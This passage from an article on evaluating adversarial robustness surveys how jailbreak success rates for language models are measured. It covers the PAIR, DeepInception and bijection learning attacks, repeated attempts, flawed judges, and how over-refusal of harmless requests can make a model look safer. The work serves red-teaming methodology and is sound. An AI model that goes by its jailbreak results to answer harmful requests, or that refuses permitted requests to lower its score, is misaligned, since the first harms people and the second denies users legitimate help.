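The attack has to target the measure being reported. In the second image, an attacker who can change the labels of 50 pixels could erase the pedestrian or turn 50 pixels of road into a false pedestrian. Pixel accuracy is 95% either way, but mIoU is 47.5% in the first case and 72.4% in the second. An attack that maximises the number of wrong pixels treats the two options as equal, so it may miss the one that lowers mIoU more. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) therefore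 designs separate losses for pixel accuracy and mIoU and combines three attacks. The 2024 study runs a larger set of attacks on every image and keeps the most successful one for each measure.

Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it, can fail in even more ways. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish attacks that make objects vanish, invent objects, change their labels or slow the detector down. Each type of attack can use a different loss, because a detector produces class probabilities, box positions and often a separate score for whether an object is present.

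The usual measure, mean average precision, combines the detector's performance at several thresholds for how closely a box must fit. Other studies report the share of missed objects or the share of images on which the attack succeeded. An attack that hides nine of the ten people in a picture makes the detector miss 90% of them, but it fails under one definition in the survey, which counts an attack as successful only if every box disappears. According to the survey, published results are hard to compare because studies also differ in their detectors, datasets, target classes and limits on queries.

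Unsurprisingly, then, ImageNet robustness predicted little about robustness on these tasks in Çağatan and colleagues' tests. Attacks removed between 73% and 78% of every frozen encoder's segmentation score on one dataset, which leaves hardly any differences between encoders to predict. The researchers suggest that the attacks mainly exploited the segmentation part of the network.

The encoders ranked differently on detection than on ImageNet. VICReg lost 48% of its accuracy on ImageNet, less than most of the other encoders, but 84% of its precision at detecting people. DINO lost 55% on ImageNet and 75% on detection, where it tied for the smallest loss. However, the detection attack used perturbations designed to transfer between models, while the ImageNet figures were averages over several other attacks, so some of the change in ranking may come from the difference in attacks.

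### Encoders that also read text

CLIP makes it possible to change the task without training anything. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and it places both kinds of feature vector in the same space. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and chooses the closest. In the notation of *Robust CLIP* (2024), with φ for the image encoder, ψ for the text encoder and $t_k$ for the phrase for class $k$, the logits are

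$$f_k(x)=\cos\left(\varphi(x),\psi(t_k)\right)$$

This is a linear probe whose weights come from the text encoder, provided we scale all the vectors to length 1, so Nern and colleagues' second theorem applies directly. The theorem shows why the list of classes matters. Suppose a cat picture has a similarity of 0.30 to "cat", 0.27 to "dog" and 0.12 to "truck", and an attack can lower the first by 0.02 and raise the others by 0.02. The prediction stays "cat" if the only other class is "truck", but the attack can change it to "dog" if "dog" is on the list, because the similarities become 0.29 for "dog" and 0.28 for "cat".

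Developers can make CLIP's image encoder more robust by fine-tuning it on attacked pictures. TeCoA does this with the class names of a labelled dataset, while FARE, from *Robust CLIP*, uses neither labels nor the text encoder. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) says that TeCoA's approach can overfit. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) likewise argues that fine-tuning on a substitute classification dataset departs too far from CLIP's original training, which weakens the encoder and limits how well its robustness transfers. If that is right, robust accuracy on the fine-tuning dataset will overstate how robust such an encoder is on other tasks.

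*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that FARE also worked on two image encoders larger than the one in the original study. These tests used a budget of 2/255 and only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the figures aren't comparable with those in RobustBench's ImageNet list.

The same study also tested attacks on text. A robust image encoder did not protect CLIP when it classified news articles with slightly altered spelling, and only models with robust encoders for both images and text withstood both kinds of attack. Making the text encoder robust barely reduced performance on images. An ImageNet score measures such a system's robustness only to attacks on images.

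## How the same problems affect attack success rates for language models

Researchers can't compute robust accuracy for a language model that answers in free text, because it has no fixed list of labels. Instead, they use an attack, or "jailbreak", to try to make the model answer requests it should refuse, such as a request for a phishing email. The attack success rate is usually the share of requests for which the attack worked, and a lower rate makes the model look safer.

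The ranking of models can again depend on three choices. The first is the attacker's search method and number of attempts, which replace the image attack. The second is the judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, and which decides whether a response counts as a success. The third is the set of requests, which defines the task. There is also no perturbation budget. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that researchers have no agreed measure of attacker effort comparable to the limit of 8/255 used for images.

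### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, start from the difference between a measured rate and the quantity it estimates. For an attacker who gets $K$ attempts at each request, that quantity is

$$\alpha_K=\mathbb{P}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{k\le K}s(R_k,P)=1\right]$$

Here $P$ is a request drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the whole range of requests we care about, and $R_k$ is the model's response on attempt $k$. The function $s$ is 1 if the response really meets the definition of success. Nobody can observe $\alpha_K$ directly, so a tester replaces $\mathcal{D}$ with a list of prompts and $s$ with a judge. Both replacements can introduce errors.

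Chouldechova and colleagues say that two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, "conceptual coherence", is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, which normally means they share the same definition of success, range of requests, conditions and number of attempts. The second, "measurement validity", is that each rate measures its quantity accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

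Identical procedures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair comparison of attack success rates. A test for toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but it can use one definition of toxicity for both. Even when two models go through the same test, their rates can be misleading if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses.

### One attempt or hundreds

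Chouldechova and colleagues found a failure of the first condition in a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% came from generating 392 responses to each request and picking the most promising, while the 31% came from a single response. If each attempt independently has a chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

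$$1-(1-p)^K$$

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 98% chance in 392. The gap between 89% and 31% is therefore not evidence that the first attack is better.

Repeating requests can greatly raise the success rate without any attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its answers made more random, 83% succeeded at least once. The study that supplied these requests had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best of 17 attacks. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but a fair baseline needs as many attempts as the attack.

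The formula also assumes that every request has the same chance of success, which matters for ranking models. Suppose model A always answers the same 2 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the rest, while model B has a 1% chance of answering each one.

| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | B |
| 100 | 2% | 63% | A |

With A's average of 2%, the formula would give a success rate of 87% after 100 attempts, but the true rate is still 2%. Curves of attack success against number of attempts can also cross, just as robustness curves can.

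Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, observed such a crossing between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The one with the lower success rate on a single attempt was ahead by 15 attempts. They model the chances for different requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and use it to extrapolate from $n$ attempts to a larger number $N$:

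$$\text{rate}_N\approx1-(1-\text{rate}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ depends on how successes are spread across requests, and it is small when many requests almost never succeed. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and $a$ is 0.3, about 80% should succeed after 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, such predictions missed the true rate by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which used each request's observed success rate, missed by 12.04 points, largely because it gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts zero chance of ever succeeding.

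Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna by changing how many responses each could produce. At first, an attack called rewriting had a success rate of 64%, and one called DeepInception had 32%. Rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds, while DeepInception had one response. When each could produce at most five responses, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. Rewriting also went from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

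Both of these reversals concern attacks. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) report figures in which two models change order with the same 100 requests and the same judge. They ran the PAIR attack in nine settings and the bijection learning attack in 36.

| Attack | Summary of its settings | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Best setting | 69% | 75% |
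| PAIR | Average setting | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| PAIR | Any setting succeeds | 88% | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Best setting | 81% | 52% |
| Bijection learning | Average setting | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Bijection learning | Any setting succeeds | 100% | 85% |

Qwen3 looks more vulnerable to PAIR in every row, and Mistral looks more vulnerable to bijection learning. The six-point gap in the first row is small for 100 requests, but the 29-point gap in the fourth row is not.

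Success over repeated attempts can also mean that every attempt works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this definition to measure reliability. If an attack works half the time on a given request, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds and a 3% chance that all five do. A paper could call either number the attack success rate.

### Judges that make different mistakes on different models

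Even with identical attempts, the judge can create a difference between models. If it recognises a share TPR of real successes (the true-positive rate) and wrongly accepts a share FPR of failures (the false-positive rate), the rate we should expect to observe for one attempt per request is

$$\text{observed rate}=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate. Suppose an attack really succeeds on 20% of requests for each of two models, and the judge catches 90% of those successes.

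| Share of all requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge catches | 18% | 18% |
| Failures that it counts as successes | 4% (5% of 80%) | 20% (25% of 80%) |
| Observed success rate | 22% | 38% |

The models are equally vulnerable, but B looks much worse because the judge wrongly counts more of its harmless answers as successful attacks. Even if B's true rate were only 10%, its observed rate would be 31.5%, still above A's. Checking that the judge is equally accurate on both models doesn't rule out a false difference between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%.

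Changing the judge has reversed the order of real models too. In one published test that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a ChatGPT judge. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. With an automated judge, o1 resisted about 87.5% of the requests and Sonnet 78.9%, a statistically significant difference. With human reviewers, the figures were 92% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance.

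Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges on eight attacks, three small models and 50 requests. The simplest judge counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third is the language model Qwen3-30B, which checks for refusal and scores how specific and convincing the answer is. Attacks in low-resource languages had a success rate of 96.0% under the phrase check, the highest of the eight, and 2.7% under the Qwen3 judge, the lowest. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses to these attacks merely translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but gave no help with the request.

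It would be wrong to conclude that one judge is simply stricter. DeepInception never succeeded according to the classifier but succeeded 37.3% of the time according to Qwen3. Nor did the choice of judge always affect the order of the models:

| Judge | All eight attacks: Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3-8B | PAIR only: Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 45% | 87% | 74% | 88% | 96% | 90% |
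| Classifier | 15% | 28% | 18% | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B | 10% | 47% | 23% | 8% | 34% | 20% |

Averaged over the attacks, all three judges rank Llama 2 as the safest model and Vicuna as the least safe. With PAIR alone, Llama 2 is the least safe according to the classifier and the safest according to Qwen3. (The Qwen3 judge also guided PAIR's search, so it wasn't an independent judge of the results.)

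Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, then with 50 attempts per request it would report a success on 39.5% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each unaltered request 100 times, the three judges reported success rates of 100%, 80% and 50%. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the rate at about 42%, so some of the reported successes were real.

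*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks judges against people on a larger scale. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful after five attacks on four models, and they agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). (The paper mistakenly attributes the 22% to the harmless responses.) On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

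The four judges were close to guessing on a difficult subset of responses, and their accuracy on all responses would be higher. People labelled only responses that a judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The labels also can't be used to count the harmful answers that the first judge missed.

False positives still distorted the comparison of attacks. In one case, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correcting for false positives. The correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In the example above, precision is 18/22 for model A and 18/38 for model B, so both corrected rates are 18%. They are equal, as the true rates are, but slightly below the true 20% because precision doesn't account for harmful responses the judge failed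 to flag.

Judge errors also make it unreliable to keep only the strongest result from many attacks. RobustBench can safely keep the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has reached, because a successful attack on an image classifier proves a failure under the test's labels. For language models, keeping the highest success rate would favour the attacks that the judge most often wrongly counts as successful.

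### Short lists and harmless "harmful" requests

Beyer and colleagues report that most popular sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often test on fewer. They cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, often without clear explanation of how the prompts were chosen. Such small samples make the sampling error large, and two papers that name the same dataset may have tested different requests. Many of the prompts are also repetitive, in English and limited to a single message.

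Some prompts in the 160-prompt set aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They also compared the set's ten prompts about political activities with OpenAI's usage policy. Answering would clearly break the policy for one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many asked only whether the model *could* do something, so a truthful "yes" might count as a successful attack.

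Harmless requests in a test set can reverse a ranking. Suppose 20 of 100 requests are harmless. Model A answers all 20, along with 4 of the 80 harmful ones, for an attack success rate of 24%. Model B refuses the harmless requests and answers 16 of the harmful ones, for a rate of 16%. B looks safer although it gave four times as many harmful answers.

A model that refuses every request has a perfect attack success rate of 0%, much like the classifier that answers "cat" to every picture. Beyer and colleagues therefore want tests to also report how often a model refuses harmless requests. They also recommend using only requests that nearly all developers would forbid, since some datasets contain questions about drugs that are legal in some places.

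Comparing categories of harm within one list is risky for another reason. If the ten prompts about fraud are blunter than the ten about hate speech, a model may refuse more of the fraud prompts without being any safer on fraud.

### Remedies and the case for a simple rate

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the quantity first, checking that answering each prompt would really count as a failure, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. With both error rates known, a tester can solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

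$$\alpha=\frac{\text{observed rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For model B, this gives (0.38 − 0.25)/(0.90 − 0.25), or 20%. To estimate the true-positive rate, people must read responses that the judge rejected as well as those it accepted. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence, and using more than one judge. More judges may not help much, though, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which nearly all judges gave the same wrong verdict.

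That paper instead proposes collecting several flagged responses per request before counting the attack as a success. If 30% of flagged responses are really harmful and the errors are independent, at least one of five will be really harmful 83% of the time. The paper also offers ReliableBench, a list of 41 requests on which judges averaged 70% accuracy. Using only these requests makes the judge more reliable but changes the task, and a model's weaknesses may lie in the requests left out.

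To account for the number of attempts, Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving every method the same number of responses, testing the unaltered requests equally often, and plotting success against attempts. Maple and colleagues want papers to report the success rate for the best setting, the average across settings, and the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds. The average depends on which settings researchers include, and the share with at least one success cannot fall as they add more.

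All this takes a lot of resources, and there is a good case for a simple rate within a fixed protocol. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) says rates are hard to compare across benchmarks because harm categories, prompts, attacks, judges and scoring rules differ. Fixing them all removes most of the choices that could favour one model, which was also the argument for AutoAttack. Beyer and colleagues concede that small tests speed up research and can reveal large effects. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model runs per prompt, so a longer list would exclude researchers with little computing power.

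A flawed judge can still rank models correctly if its error rates are the same for each model. The observed gap between two models is then the true gap multiplied by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. If those rates are 90% and 25%, attack success rates of 20% and 40% would be measured as 38% and 51%.

If a judge's error rates differ between models but stay within known limits, a large enough gap in measured attack success still shows which model is more vulnerable. Suppose a judge catches 90% of successes on every model and its false-positive rate is always between 5% and 25%. Judge error can then create a gap of at most 20 points between equally vulnerable models, so with a larger gap, the model with the higher measured rate must be more vulnerable, apart from sampling error. This 20-point limit applies only when there is one attempt per request. Over ten attempts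 with independent errors, the measured rates could be 40% for one model and 94% for another even if neither had ever given a harmful answer.
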